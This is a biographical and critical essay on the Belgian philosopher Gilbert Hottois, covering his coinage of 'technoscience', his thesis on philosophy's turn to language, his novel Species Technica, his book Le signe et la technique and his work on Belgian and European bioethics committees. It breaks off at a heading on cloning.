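# Gilbert Hottois: a life and work in the philosophy of technoscience, bioethics and transhumanism

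## Studies in Brussels, the doctoral thesis and the word "technoscience" (1946 to 1979)

Gilbert Hottois (29 March 1946 to 16 March 2019) was a Belgian philosopher who studied and then taught at the Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB), the French-language secular university in Brussels. He brought the word "technoscience" into French philosophy as a name for contemporary science, seen as inseparable from technology because it intervenes in things and makes them as well as describing them. From the mid-1980s he helped to build bioethics in Belgium, and his last books deal with science fiction and with transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits. From his doctoral thesis of 1976 onward, he kept returning to the question of what becomes of philosophy and ethics if technology can remake the human species.

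### Early reading and studies

Hottois discovered science fiction at ten or twelve. His former student and later co-editor Jean-Noël Missa (2021), in *Gilbert Hottois y "Species Technica"*, quotes at length from notes Hottois wrote for an intellectual autobiography he did not live to finish. Hottois recalls that his passion was not philosophical at first. He read the adventure novels of the Bob Morane series, then the cheap paperbacks of the publisher Fleuve Noir. He did not believe the stories, but he imagined that people might one day be able to do such things. He also tried writing a few, including one in which humans turn out to be a kind of robot invented by extraterrestrials.

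He largely gave up this reading when he took up philosophy, but he says it had already shaped the imagination behind his later criticism of the philosophers. His account calls for some caution because he gave it in old age, when he had just returned to the subject he says he started from. The thesis supports it, though, since its last part draws openly on science-fiction writers.

According to his own notes, Hottois studied for his degree in Romance philology from 1963 to 1967. Missa (2022) writes in *Éloge de Gilbert Hottois* that he began the degree at the ULB in 1973, at seventeen. Hottois was born in March 1946 and turned seventeen in 1963, so "1973" is almost certainly a slip for 1963. He received his degree in philosophy in 1973, completed his doctorate under Jean Paumen in 1976, and became a professor at the ULB in 1979. Paumen lectured on Kant and on Heidegger's analysis of boredom,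 and Hottois later based Professor Jauret, a character in his novel *Species Technica*, on him.

Hottois studied philology, then philosophy, and then took a chair at the same university, as his neighbour Maurice Weyembergh had done before him. Weyembergh, a few years older, lived next door to the Hottois family in Haren, on the edge of Brussels. When the family came home late, Hottois's mother would point to a lit window on the first floor and tell her son, in her Flemish dialect, that Maurice was still studying. Weyembergh remained one of his closest friends for life. The two edited several books together, and Weyembergh published a late work on the technological future in a series that Hottois directed.

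Philosophy disappointed Hottois. He had expected to find truth and meaning in philosophers' books, and Missa quotes him naming two early experiences that ended this expectation. One was the apparent nonsense of certain texts, where he names Marcel (presumably Gabriel Marcel, the French Christian existentialist). The other was the wordiness of French philosophy in the 1960s and 1970s, where he names his own teacher, Pierre Verstraeten. His disappointment led him to turn to the language of philosophy, and then to language in general. His 1976 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein's philosophy of language came out of this interest. Wittgenstein was a natural choice because he held that many philosophical problems arise from misunderstandings about how words work.

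### The quarrel with the post-1968 left

Hottois studied in the years after May 1968, when Marxism shaped much of the intellectual discussion in French-speaking universities. Missa describes the thesis as a critical reaction to the left's omnipresent and at times tyrannical discourse. This is a friend's account, but Hottois's first article, from 1972, supports at least the claim that he was critical of that discourse.

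The article, Hottois's first publication, was a commentary on a book by Verstraeten, a brilliant lecturer on Sartre's *Being and Nothingness* whom Hottois would later remember as the model of the long-winded thinker. Hottois wrote it to read aloud in Verstraeten's seminar. Verstraeten then suggested publishing it in the *Annales de l'Institut de Philosophie*, where he sat on the editorial board.

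In it Hottois asks why human possibilities should be reduced to a Marxist-inspired political and economic strategy. He observes that Marxist tactics rely entirely on the physical and biological constitution of the natural human individual, and make no provision for a "concrete" transformation of human beings and their natural needs. He suggests that other approaches might be more revolutionary and more effective.

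Hottois objects that Marxists leave the most important thing, the human organism, unchanged. A revolution can redistribute property and reorganise work, but people will still have the same biological needs and lifespan. This is an unusual criticism, since a conservative would have said that Marxists want to change too much, and a liberal that they want to change it by the wrong means. Hottois's article also sets out a programme when it says that the concept most urgently in need of revision is that of technology, of "technoscientific" practice. This wording comes from the Spanish version of Missa's article, and if the translation is faithful, Hottois was using the adjective four years before the noun appears in his thesis.

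### The argument of the thesis

Hottois called the thesis, in its French title, an essay on the causes, forms and limits of the inflation of language in contemporary philosophy. In 1979 the university press in Brussels published a shortened version, without the notes, as *L'inflation du langage dans la philosophie contemporaine*. Hottois condensed the argument again in 1984 for *Le signe et la technique*, the book that made him known abroad.

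Hottois begins by observing that philosophers used to make claims about what exists, what nature is made of and what a human being is, but in the twentieth century they increasingly discuss language. He calls this condition "secondarity". A physicist, for example, uses the word "cause" to say that one event produced another, while a philosopher asks what the word means, how people use it, or what follows from a sentence that contains it. The philosopher's discourse is secondary because somebody else has to speak about the world before it can start.

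Hottois describes two forms of secondarity. He calls one "metalinguistic" and finds it in English-language philosophers such as Bertrand Russell and A. J. Ayer. In this form, the philosopher analyses the logic of a language from a position above it. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), Ayer openly accepted the consequence that the propositions of philosophy are linguistic and not factual.

Hottois calls the other form "adlinguistic" and associates it with the heirs of Martin Heidegger. These philosophers write from within language and towards it, rather than viewing it from above. They attend to old words and inherited texts, and their work adds to language more than it theorises about it. In a later lecture, *La technoscience*, Hottois explains that for Heidegger language is the being of man and the dwelling of Being, and that any rescue from the technological age must come through a new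 way of thinking and speaking.

Analytic philosophers and the followers of Heidegger generally regarded each other as opposites. Hottois saw the same problem in both, and an especially acute case of it in French philosophy of the 1960s and 1970s. He extended the criticism to the philosophy of science, where one might least expect it to apply. Guchet (2011) reports in *Les technosciences* that, according to Hottois, the Vienna Circle (a group of logically minded philosophers active between the wars), Karl Popper, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend all assumed that science was above all a matter of theories and symbols. Hottois called this picture "logotheoretical".

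Early in the thesis, Hottois offers a hypothesis to explain this withdrawal, that contemporary philosophy has shut out "techno-science". Missa identifies the passage as Hottois's first use of the noun, which he still hyphenated. His French word for "shut out" is *forclos* (foreclosed), a term that Jacques Lacan's psychoanalysis had made current for something a mind never admits among its symbols at all, rather than merely represses. Much of the argument depends on this word, because philosophers work with symbols such as names, concepts, stories and interpretations. A technology that acts directly on matter, bodies and brains needs none of these to work, and nobody can predict from an interpretation what it will do next. Hottois then asks whether philosophy lost its hold on reality because techno-science had been extending its own. If so, philosophers' fascination with language is a symptom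 of that loss, and they concentrate on language because it is the one subject that still seems to be theirs.

In his notes, Hottois allows that philosophers may be unable to think about the technoscientific universe or may refuse to do so. A refusal could be corrected, but an inability perhaps could not. The thesis seems to depend on both explanations. Hottois wanted to redirect philosophy towards technoscience, which would be pointless if philosophers were simply incapable of thinking about it.

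The diagnosis is open to an obvious historical objection. Russell turned to logical analysis because he was trying to put mathematics on a secure footing and had run into paradoxes, not because he feared machines. Philosophers can have good reasons of their own for studying language, and a coincidence in time isn't enough to tie a symptom to a cause. Hottois poses the link as a question, which is about as much as the evidence allows.

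Heidegger seems to pose a second difficulty, because he wrote one of the century's best-known essays on technology, and the French thinker Jacques Ellul had been writing about the subject since the 1950s. Hottois has a better answer here. In the same lecture, he grants that both men took technology seriously but objects that both ultimately put language first. They hoped that human beings would be saved by taking on their condition symbolically, never by rebuilding it. Hottois finds the same limit even in Gilbert Simondon, the French philosopher of technical objects, who was not hostile to machines. Simondon held that technology should transform the physical environment while people themselves change only through culture. Hottois had made the same objection in 1972, but only against Marxists.

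### The cosmic wall

Hottois titled the third part of the thesis *Le mur cosmique* (the cosmic wall) and reprinted it in 2013 in *Généalogies philosophique, politique et imaginaire de la technoscience*. The wall is the point at which symbols stop being useful. Looking back, Hottois describes speculation and symbol-making as extinguished when they face unprecedented technical possibilities. A philosopher can ask what human beings will be in the very distant future, but the answer depends on techniques based on knowledge nobody has yet, and no doctrine of human nature or of history helps to predict it.

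To illustrate this, Hottois went back to his early reading. Missa lists the writers who mattered most to him as Stanisław Lem, with *His Master's Voice* and *Summa Technologiae*; Arthur C. Clarke, with *Report on Planet Three*; and Carl Sagan, with *The Cosmic Connection*. Missa calls all three science-fiction authors, but only *His Master's Voice* is a novel. The other books are essays, speculation and popular science. This fits Missa's remark that Hottois cited only works with some academic relevance and kept the paperbacks out of sight. The novel suits the argument very well because Lem's scientists receive what seems to be a message from the stars and can put fragments of it to physical use, but never find out what it means.

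The list also shows a weakness. According to Missa, nearly all of Hottois's scientific culture at this stage came from science fiction, popular science and the futurology of writers such as Alvin Toffler and Joël de Rosnay. Hottois criticised philosophers for not knowing what happens in laboratories, but he knew laboratories mostly from books himself. This does not refute the thesis, which concerns what philosophers leave out, but it helps explain why the thesis presents "techno-science" more as a cosmic power than as work that particular people do with particular equipment.

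Three adjectives that later became common appear in these pages, "transhuman", "posthuman" and "abhuman", the last suggesting a departure from the human. "Transhuman" occurs in the passage that introduces "techno-science", where Hottois speaks of a cosmos with transhuman possibilities. Missa concludes that the theme of transhumanism dominates the work from the start, as a question about the far future rather than a cause to campaign for. That qualification is needed, and "dominates" may still be too strong, since Missa himself counts only a few occurrences of "posthuman" and "abhuman". In the sentence about the cosmos, the transhuman possibilities also belong to the universe rather than to anyone's plans for self-improvement. The three words convey, as Missa also says, that the human species is temporary on a cosmic scale.

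The thesis ends with a discussion of human dignity. Existentialist philosophers had placed dignity in accepting one's condition, and above all in facing one's finitude, the fact that one is limited and will die. Hottois describes an ultimate dignity that seeks to affirm itself elsewhere, in "the audacity and the risk of the negation" of human nature. He adds at once that there is no exaltation in the remark. Somebody who negates human nature by technical means has no assurance of gaining anything worth having, and Hottois does not say that people ought to do it, only that dignity may now lie in the risk.

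### Who coined "technoscience"?

In his encyclopedia entry *Technoscience*, Hottois dates the coinage of the word to the 1970s and gives the title of his 1978 article "Éthique et techno-science" as the "first important occurrence". That article linked the word to the question of what we are to make of human beings, in light of evolution and the possibility of technical intervention. The noun already appears in his thesis, in 1976. Guchet, writing from outside Hottois's circle, calls him the inventor of the term and dates its regular use to the mid-1970s. Loeve, Guchet and Bensaude Vincent (2018), in *Is There a French Philosophy of Technology?*, also credit him with coining it, but they date this to the early 1980s, which is too late given the thesis and the 1978 title.

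The word "technoscience" has also been attributed to Gaston Bachelard, the French philosopher of science, who is said to have used it in 1953. Hottois, in the encyclopedia entry, credits Bachelard only with the expression *science technique*, in a book of 1934. Hottois is hardly a neutral judge, but the case for his originality does not depend on who used the word first, because even if Bachelard did, he meant something different by it. Bachelard saw that instruments help to constitute what scientists study, but he still thought of an instrument as a theory in material form. Hottois wanted to stop giving theory priority altogether, and he wanted the word to cover everything in science that is not theory or symbol, which includes much more than instruments.

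Hottois himself later found an American political use of the term "technoscience", so he may not have been the first person to write it. It is safer to say that he had made it a concept in French-language philosophy by 1976, and he seems to have done so independently.

The OncoMouse, an example from *Technoscience*, shows why he wanted the concept. Cancer researchers have used this line of genetically modified mice since the 1980s. The mouse is both a living animal and a patented invention. It is a product that is also used to produce knowledge, so asking whether it belongs to science or technology is pointless. The question is equally pointless for definitions that look purely theoretical, since philosophers who help define death also help settle when a surgeon may remove organs.

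By the time such examples were familiar, other people were using the word for different purposes. In Hottois's summary, Jean-François Lyotard, the philosopher of postmodernity, saw technoscience as the fulfilment of Descartes's project of making human beings masters and possessors of nature, a project that had become technocratic and tied to capitalism. This is a thin summary of a rival's view. Sebbah (2018), in *Lyotard on the (in)humanity of technoscience*, finds a more original conception in which vulnerability and the "inhuman" play a part, though it appears relatively late in Lyotard's work.

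Bruno Latour, the French sociologist of science, preferred the plural. In *Science in Action* (1987) he used "technosciences" for science as people actually make it, through alliances and conflicts that involve institutions, machines and animals as well as researchers. Hottois remarks that Latour brought society, more than technology, into science. Guchet also points out that Latour's word marks a new way of looking at any science, not a new kind of science. Hottois, by contrast, was making a historical claim that contemporary science really differs from the contemplative enterprise philosophers had taken it for.

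Loeve and colleagues write that Hottois lost control of the word "technoscience", which came to be used more widely as it lost content. In France it was increasingly used as a term of abuse for science controlled by economic and industrial interests, and Guchet cites the judgement that it had become a matter for journalists and activists more than for philosophers of science. Hottois disliked this usage for a reason that goes back to his thesis. He objects in the encyclopedia entry that people who speak of technoscience only as domination and control leave out exploration, research and creativity.

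## A novel and Le signe et la technique: technology as the opposite of language (1981 to 1984)

By 1981 Hottois believed he had said all he could in philosophy. That year he published *Pour une métaphilosophie du langage*, which his autobiographical notes describe as a shorter version of the 1979 book on the inflation of language. His own conclusion had brought him to the "cosmic wall", which left him little reason to write more philosophy. Missa compares his state of mind to Wittgenstein's after the *Tractatus*, when Wittgenstein thought he had finished with philosophical problems.

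Hottois got out of the impasse by writing a science-fiction novel, *Species Technica*, in about two weeks during the Easter holidays of 1981.

### The novel

The novel is set in the near future. André Gillian, a philosopher from Brussels, has written a book with the same title as the novel, in which he cautiously supports research into using technology to go beyond the human. Professor Alcherson, who admires the book, invites him to lecture at an institute for biocybernetic research at Gador, in Andalusia. Meanwhile, Gillian is searching for his kidnapped wife and son. He learns that the institute belongs to a network run by the Technoscientists, who secretly experiment with altering human beings and combining them with machines. The Anarchecs, terrorists hostile to technoscience, are fighting the Technoscientists. People now divide over technology itself, and the old quarrel between a conservative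 right and a progressive left no longer matters.

Gillian blames the Anarchecs for the kidnapping, but the trail leads to the Technoscientists' main project, "Sons of Man", which aims to produce a successor to humanity. They are building a "cybernetic mosaic", a network of computers coupled to human nerve tissue, and they expect it to give them instructions for creating an "entity of the future". The project's director, Spinrad, has taken the brain of Gillian's son for the mosaic. Gillian tries to destroy the creature, but Spinrad's followers capture him and drive him into dementia by technical means. They act on his brain instead of refuting his philosophy, and Hottois would soon put this kind of power at the centre of *Le signe et la technique*.

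In his opening lecture at Gador, Gillian asks whether people have the right to take the human being apart and turn it into something they do not know, or whether engineers should only protect *Homo sapiens* as millions of years of evolution have made it. He then suggests that good and evil may be values of one species, in which case they cannot guide a process meant to go beyond it.

Gillian is convinced that someone, somewhere, will always try whatever is possible, and he thinks this is good. He says humanity is so well preserved that it may be starting to rot. Missa regards Gillian as Hottois's double and finds the same views in Hottois, expressed more cautiously. The plot complicates the comparison, because Gillian loses his son to one of the attempts he welcomes.

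Gérard Klein, a French science-fiction writer and editor, was one of the readers who assessed the manuscript. He found it too conceptual for a series aimed at the general public, and it was not until 2002 that Hottois published it. By then Hottois had noticed that its title has the same initials as *Le signe et la technique*. Missa quotes him as saying that *Le signe et la technique* formulates in concepts what the novel expresses through metaphor and narrative.

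### Talking to a patient and acting on a brain

Hottois opens *Le signe et la technique* (1984) with the old definition of the human being as the animal that speaks. People turn space into a world and time into a history by naming things and ranking them by value. A wood, for example, becomes a sacred grove or the edge of a kingdom, though the trees themselves don't change.

Technology does not belong to this order. Hottois (1986), in *L'inflation du langage et la dissociation du sens dans la philosophie contemporaine*, restated the contrast for an audience of philosophers in Québec. A symbolic relation gives meaning to a forest without consuming it, whereas a technical relation is operative, a physical intervention that replaces the natural order with another. He says the difference is most noticeable when people apply technology to one another, and he takes psychoanalysis as his example.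 An analyst treats a disturbance of meaning with words, while a neurologist can raise or lower pain, pleasure or aggression by sending current into chosen areas of the brain.

Goffi (1988), in *Gilbert Hottois, penseur de la technique*, develops the example with his own case. In the talking cure, the analyst gives no medicine. The patient "suffers from language" and recovers, if at all, by speaking and regaining a hold on his or her own symbols. Goffi contrasts this with the case of phencyclidine (PCP), a veterinary anaesthetic that became a widely used street drug. He cites a 1984 medical article, according to which no clinician could tell a PCP psychosis from schizophrenia with a sudden onset. Both conditions seemed to involve a disturbance of dopamine, a molecule that carries signals between nerve cells, so doctors hoped for quick progress on the chemistry of the illness. If dopamine is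 at fault, a physician can in principle correct it, whatever the patient's words mean. Goffi remarks that the neurotic at least has a destiny, while regulating dopamine is only biochemistry, but he thinks the chemical treatment works much better.

This is an unfair comparison of treatments. Analysts mostly treated neuroses, and schizophrenia is a different and more serious condition. Goffi's doctors were reporting a hope for research and had no cure, and pharmacologists have since traced PCP's effects mainly to the receptors for another molecule, glutamate. The contrast between symbolic and operative still holds, because it concerns how an intervention works. A conversation changes a brain too, but only through what the patient takes the words to mean, while a drug also works on someone who has no idea what it is.

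### Evolution without a driver

Hottois next considers how technology grows, comparing it to life. *L'accompagnamento filosofico alle tecnoscienze* (Vacca, 2008), a Padua master's thesis that follows the book closely, describes three stages. In biological evolution, mutations occur without any purpose. History begins with beings who speak, who change through traditions, stories and choices. In the third stage, which Hottois calls techno-evolution, technical changes, like mutations, alter living things from outside any story. Inventions combine with one another in every direction, and nobody intends the whole. Technology needs people in order to grow, but they carry it along more than they direct it. Goffi concludes that whatever is technically possible will be done one day.

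The comparison is weakest at that last step. Mutations arise blindly, but natural selection then removes most of them. Buyers, investors and governments also select among technologies, and they have purposes. None of them oversees the total result, as Hottois could reply, but it does not follow that every possibility will come about.

His account of growth leads him to attack the instrumental view of technology. He means the belief that technology is how humanity will finally become what it essentially is, not the observation that a car is a means of transport. His model case is Marxism, in which technical progress frees people from necessity, and at the end of history they can live out a nature that was theirs all along.

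For this to work, human nature has to stay fixed while technology serves it. But technology can act on conception, learning, perception, inner experience, ageing and death, so it can alter the nature that was supposed to determine what technology is for. Hottois therefore describes humanity as a *species technica*, "a plastic knot of possibilities" that no one can anticipate. Goffi adds that if biochemists put a permanent end to ageing, the resulting people would find most philosophy from Plato's *Phaedo* to Heidegger's *Being and Time* as impenetrable as a layman finds rock formations, because philosophers wrote it for beings who expect to die.

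In *Future Shock* (1970), the American futurologist Alvin Toffler had drawn a hopeful conclusion from the same powers, inviting humanity to take conscious charge of its own evolution. Hottois thought this naive and mocked people who blow "anthropo-theological trumpets" for an evolutionary epic under human command. He argued that to steer evolution, we would have to know beforehand what a given trial will do to human beings. But researchers run trials because they do not know, and he had already pointed out in the thesis that later techniques will depend on knowledge nobody has yet.

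This is a good argument against any plan with a known destination. It is weaker against a modest kind of steering, in which people try something small, look at the result and correct it, without having to predict the future. But if a trial changes how people judge, they may no longer recognise the result as a mistake.

Hottois is left with a future that is open without limit and that nobody can foresee. In his thesis he had called the experience of facing such a future the cosmic wall, and in 1984 he renamed it "black transcendence". It is a transcendence because it leads beyond anything human beings now are, and black because we can neither predict it nor give it a meaning. He liked to ask what will become of man in a million years. Goffi compares this to asking, at the end of the Pliocene (some two and a half million years ago), how a few upright runners on the steppe would evolve.

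Black transcendence is not a demon, because, as Vacca explains, demonising technology gives it a face and a story. This brings it back into the realm of symbols and makes it seem much less strange than Hottois thinks it is.

### What happens to ethics

In the book, Hottois turns Gillian's worry about good and evil into an argument. He sums up technological growth in the formula "everything is possible", which in practice becomes an instruction to do whatever can be done. He calls this instruction "an-ethical" because it is indifferent to good and evil. Anyone who followed it without limit would eventually remake the species, and might replace humans with beings that have no moral experience, leaving no one for whom anything is right or wrong.

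For the same reason, ethics cannot simply be applied to technology from inside. Moral categories belong to the human form of life. Using them to assess a posthuman future would mean judging one species by the standards of another, and the species that supplies the standards can itself be altered.

Hottois claims more here than his reasons support. He writes that ethical sensibility *will* no longer exist in such a universe, because the programme includes the *possible* reconstruction of the species. But remade beings might keep a moral sense, or have a finer one than ours. He has shown that there is a risk, which is unusual because nobody would be left to regret the worst outcome.

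Hottois's response is to protect the capacity for ethics before any particular ethics. In the last part of the book, he makes protecting ethical sensibility his criterion, calls for prudence and describes human beings as mediators between sign and technology. He titled the final chapter "A humanism without illusions". He left the practical side to a smaller book of the same year, *Pour une éthique dans un univers technicien*. In 2018 he reissued the larger book as *Le signe et la technique*, with a new afterword.

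### Ellul's preface and Goffi's objection

Jacques Ellul wrote the preface to *Le signe et la technique*. Boladeras (2021), in *Gilbert Hottois (29/03/1946 - 16/03/2019)*, quotes him praising the book as a rigorous and truly philosophical reflection, critical without taking sides in advance and radical in going to the root. Ellul thought its strength was that Hottois had found a common measure between man, whom philosophers had always studied, and technology, which had seemed foreign to them. Human beings were technical from the start, Ellul writes, but the world of technical means has since taken root separately from language and harshly imposed its law on everything living.

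Ellul's praise for a common measure is odd, because Hottois insists in the book that sign and technology have none. Ellul seems to mean that Hottois brought the two into confrontation when most philosophers had avoided doing so. The remark about a harsh law is also closer to Ellul's own thinking, which Hottois discussed that year in an unpublished paper, *La tyrannie technicienne dans l'oeuvre de J. Ellul*. Hottois told his Québec audience not to mistake his analysis for an attack on technology.

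Goffi reads the book as a call for lucid resistance. Hottois recognises how radical it would be to embrace black transcendence, and he declines to do so. He defends the possibility of having a morality rather than any particular one, and his test is whether an authentically human life continues on earth. Goffi argues that enthusiasts who call it humanity's destiny to plunge into whatever technology makes possible are inconsistent, because giving humanity a destiny brings back the human-centred story Hottois had rejected. To be consistent, they would have to embrace black transcendence silently.

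Goffi admits that such a life is hard to define, since the survival of the biological species is not enough. He suggests that it may be a life in which people still face what Karl Jaspers called limit situations, such as death and guilt. At the extreme, the choice is between power, which realises every possibility and eliminates humanity, and a prudence guided by love, which keeps humanity and gives up some possibilities. This reading fits the last part of the book very well, but it fits the novelist less well, since Gillian had leaned the other way three years earlier.

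Goffi's main objection concerns the word "techno-science" itself. Hottois maintains that modern researchers no longer have a theoretical vocation. He answers those who cite pure research that its purity is mathematical, and that mathematics is the manipulation of blind signs. Goffi recognises this as instrumentalism, the doctrine that physicists devise formalisms to predict experimental results and do not describe or explain anything. He sees no need to accept it. A theory can explain without predicting, and Darwin's is the standard example. Realists such as Karl Popper and Mario Bunge, who hold that theories are about something, still offer a serious alternative. And if science were only formalism, nobody could popularise it, yet people seem to do so. Goffi concludes that if science still includes theory, it differs at least in principle from technology, and strictly speaking there is no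 techno-science.

Hottois answers only part of this in his texts. He gives his reasons in the Québec lecture, which predates Goffi's article and so isn't a reply to it. He argues that modern science established itself through mathematics and experiment, and that both are operative. Leibniz already called calculating thought "blind", because people can calculate without attending to what the signs mean. That is a fair description of how scientists work, but it doesn't show that they explain nothing. Hottois's own example suggests otherwise, since he relies on what researchers have discovered about neurotransmitters to argue that chemistry conditions mood and memory.

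Hottois's argument about popularisation is better. According to Vacca, he treats physicists' pictures of particles and waves as metaphors that create an illusion of access to things people can only calculate and manipulate. This may be right for quantum physics, but it is hard to extend to natural selection, which a reader can understand without equations.

Goffi's conclusion is also too strong. Science and technology can differ in principle and still be inseparable in practice. Vacca attributes this position to Hottois, with inseparable theoretical and operative poles, of which the operative one leads. On this view, theories may be true and explanatory, but scientists need instruments and calculation to reach and test them. Hottois could keep the word "technoscience" and the claim that the future is opaque, which requires only that nobody knows tomorrow's discoveries. He would have to drop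 the claim that science is no longer a way of speaking about the world, and his opposition between sign and technology would be less sharp.

Hottois did come back to the problem in *Philosophy of Science, Philosophy of Technology*, where he complains that most philosophers of technology had ignored the philosophy of science, and looks for what could give the notion of technoscience a meaning. In the 2017 afterword, he counts the "essentialist and literary" style of his 1984 book among the things he had since abandoned.

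## Bioethics: a research centre, committees and encyclopaedias (1984 to 2010)

In *Le signe et la technique*, Hottois doubted that ethics could have any influence on technology. He was already less sceptical in *Pour une éthique dans un univers technicien*, a smaller book he published the same year. Over the next two decades, he spent much of his working time advising governments on what doctors and researchers should be free to do.

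### What shall we make of the human being?

Missa distinguishes the two books of 1984 by their questions. "What will become of the human being in a million years?" is theoretical, and Hottois thinks nobody can answer it. "What shall we make of the human being?" is practical and urgent. In the smaller book, Hottois still holds that science develops largely on its own, but he adds that this does not simply remove ethical choice, since people keep some power to slow or encourage a line of research.

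Hottois sees three possible answers to the practical question. People could try everything that technoscience makes possible. They could try none of it and preserve natural humanity as it is. Or they could try some possibilities and not others, according to a criterion they would still have to find. He chooses the third answer, which he identifies with prudence, and thinks the other two oversimplify the problem.

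He returned to these options in his 1990 book on bioethics, which the philosopher Georges Legault reviewed in *Gilbert Hottois, Le paradigme bioéthique* (1993). In Legault's account, the middle course is open only to people who recognise how much symbols matter to human beings and refuse to turn any theory into dogma. Each condition seems to correspond to one of the extremes, since people who try everything treat symbols as irrelevant and those who want to conserve natural humanity make one theory of human nature absolute.

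Hottois found "the good" too vague and misleading to serve as the criterion. He kept the criterion from *Le signe et la technique*, the protection of ethical sensibility, meaning people's feeling that human beings have value because they are the source of all value. He had already ruled out human nature as a standard because technoscience can modify it. Technoscience can presumably modify ethical sensibility too, but this is less of a problem for Hottois because he needs that sensibility only as something to protect.

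The criterion clearly settles the case of a drug that would abolish conscience, but it is much less useful for the disputes that reach a health minister. A couple who want *in vitro* fertilisation (IVF) and a priest who condemns it both have an ethical sense, and both will keep it whoever wins. For cases like this, Hottois needed a way for people to settle on a rule together.

### The colloquium and the CRIB

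Wivina Demeester, the Belgian state secretary for public health, was planning a large national colloquium for 1987 on bioethics in the 1990s. She wanted people from the country's different religious and philosophical currents and from all its language communities. Only the Catholic universities had worked on bioethics in any depth, so she asked Hottois to provide a secular voice. He accepted because he considered bioethics part of the philosophy of technology. Missa traces Hottois's conversion to bioethics to this invitation. Since Hottois had already published a book on ethics, it may be more accurate to say that Demeester gave him a public role.

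According to Boladeras, Hottois helped to organise the colloquium in 1985 and 1986 and met the biologist Charles Susanne there. The two founded the Centre de recherches interdisciplinaires en bioéthique (CRIB) at the ULB. Missa dates the foundation to 1986, Boladeras says the centre began work in 1986-87, and the university gives 1987 on its *CRIB* page. The three dates probably refer to stages of the same academic year. The centre brought together doctors, biologists, lawyers and philosophers, and the university describes the centre's approach as pluralistic and free-thinking. In 1988 Hottois and Susanne edited *Bioéthique et libre-examen*, named after the ULB's principle of free inquiry, under which no authority may settle a question in advance.

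Hottois also edited *Évaluer la technique* (1988), ten papers from a separate Brussels colloquium on the ethics of technology. A reviewer found them very uneven and complained that the philosophers had treated technology as something quite abstract. It would have been harder to say this of Hottois after he had spent some years on committees. Missa says he taught himself a good deal of biomedicine from the scientists he met there.

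Missa first met Hottois in 1985, when he was finishing medical school and had to sit an oral examination in the history of philosophy. They discussed Saint Anselm's proof of the existence of God, which Missa believes they never did again. He then worked under Hottois, later alongside him, and eventually took over the CRIB. Pascal Chabot, a younger researcher at the centre, wrote his thesis on Simondon under Hottois's supervision and published it in 2003. That year he and Hottois also edited a book on philosophers and technology.

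### Le paradigme bioéthique

Hottois set out his view of the field in *Le paradigme bioéthique* (1990), which soon appeared in Spanish, Portuguese and Italian. He defines bioethics as a set of questions raised by technoscience's growing power to intervene in living things, especially but not only human beings. The questions are ethical because they involve values that people can settle only by choosing. For example, no experiment can show whether a doctor should offer fertility treatment to a single woman.

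Defined this way, bioethics is broader than medical ethics, though Boladeras remarks that health professionals often confuse the two. It also covers the genetic modification of plants and animals, the preservation of species and the management of the biosphere. At one end it is close to the philosophy of human rights, and at the other to a philosophy of nature. Hottois continued to regard it as one part, perhaps the most developed, of a philosophy of technoscience.

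The book is unusual in that Hottois set some seventy-five extracts from other writers into his own text. In Legault's account, Hottois argues that human beings are now responsible for what evolution does next, and that they can't set their cultural history aside when they choose. He therefore recommends a pragmatic approach, in which people admit that they cannot foresee everything and deal with each question using the knowledge they have. In 1984 he had mocked the idea that humanity could steer its own evolution, but six years later he accepted a modest kind of steering, without a known destination.

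In *Les enjeux philosophiques laïques de la bioéthique* (1995), Hottois argues that bioethics appeared when it did because two changes happened together. Modern societies lost their common values as individuals claimed the right to live by their own, and medicine became experimental and far more powerful. Neither change would have been enough by itself, and he remarks that a morally united and stable society would have no bioethical debate. Bioethicists therefore have to ask how far individuals may decide what is done with their own bodies, and how far society may stop them.

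He wanted that freedom to be wide, and he also defended the freedom of research. He argued that much of the fear of biomedicine comes from words. People speak of a "test-tube baby" when the tube never holds more than thirty-two cells. He also attacked the "heuristics of fear" of Hans Jonas, the German-born philosopher who advised people facing an uncertain future to decide as though the worst forecast will come true. Hottois replied that the only way to remove all unknown risk from research is to stop the research.

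In 1984 Hottois had treated the unpredictability of research as a reason for caution, but he now saw it mainly as a reason to leave researchers free. He had not given up caution, however. In a 2006 interview for the *Forum de la Responsabilité Scientifique*, he called for an active "cosmic prudence" and counted research among its pillars. He added that an open future is a condition of human freedom and of unlimited hope for the species.

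Hottois was equally hard on the slippery-slope argument, according to which a society that permits one doubtful practice will be unable to refuse the next. He called it the anti-humanist argument *par excellence*, because it assumes that people who have started something can no longer judge or stop. But he had come close to assuming this himself in 1984, when he described a technical order in which people carry technology along more than they direct it. His objection also works only against the claim that the slide is inevitable. A first exception may still make a second one more likely, for instance because courts follow precedent, and this has to be checked case by case.

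### The Belgian and European committees

Hottois sat on the European Commission's Group of Advisers on the Ethics of Biotechnology from 1994 to 1997 and on its successor, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, from 1998 to 2000. He also belonged to the Belgian Advisory Committee on Bioethics until 2010. Boladeras gives 1995 as the year he joined, and Missa gives 1996. The committee was formally established in 1993 but began its work only in 1996, so he may have been named in 1995. He compared the two bodies in a 2005 article with the same title as his 1990 book, *Le paradigme bioéthique*.

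The European group had twelve independent experts, who mostly answered questions from the Commission on subjects such as gene therapy, patents, tissue banks and doping in sport. They wrote short opinions, laid out like legislation, that every member was meant to be able to accept. In the opinions he studied, from 1994 to 2000, Hottois found only one reservation by an individual member. The experts reached agreement by avoiding questions that divided them, such as the moral status of the embryo, and by bargaining. In their opinion on stem cells, they allowed research on embryos left over from fertility treatment, which some members would have forbidden, but rejected the creation of embryos for research, which others wanted to permit.

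In 1997 the group also distinguished three things to examine in a research project. Reviewers should look at the researchers' methods, including the risks and the subjects' consent, and then at the project's aims. They should also consider possible later uses, but only as an indication, because these depend on people outside science.

The Belgian committee was much larger, with about seventy members and substitutes, all volunteers. Doctors were the biggest group, and there were about ten philosophers and theologians. The authorities balanced Catholics against non-believers and left against right, but members spoke only for themselves. A small working group drafted each opinion with outside experts, the full committee discussed it, and the group revised the text before a final discussion. The committee was supposed to answer within six months but never did, usually taking between one and two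 years. By then, the minister who had asked the question had often left office.

The committee's members did not vote. Its rules required each opinion to report all the views they had expressed, and the members' consensus was on the document as a whole. Hottois counts only seven of the 32 opinions from 1997 to 2004 as unanimous or nearly so, and at least five as deeply divided. None of the seven concerned the moral status of the embryo or the end of life. Members agreed about technical matters and some broad principles, such as equal access to care.

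### Cloning and pragmatic consensus

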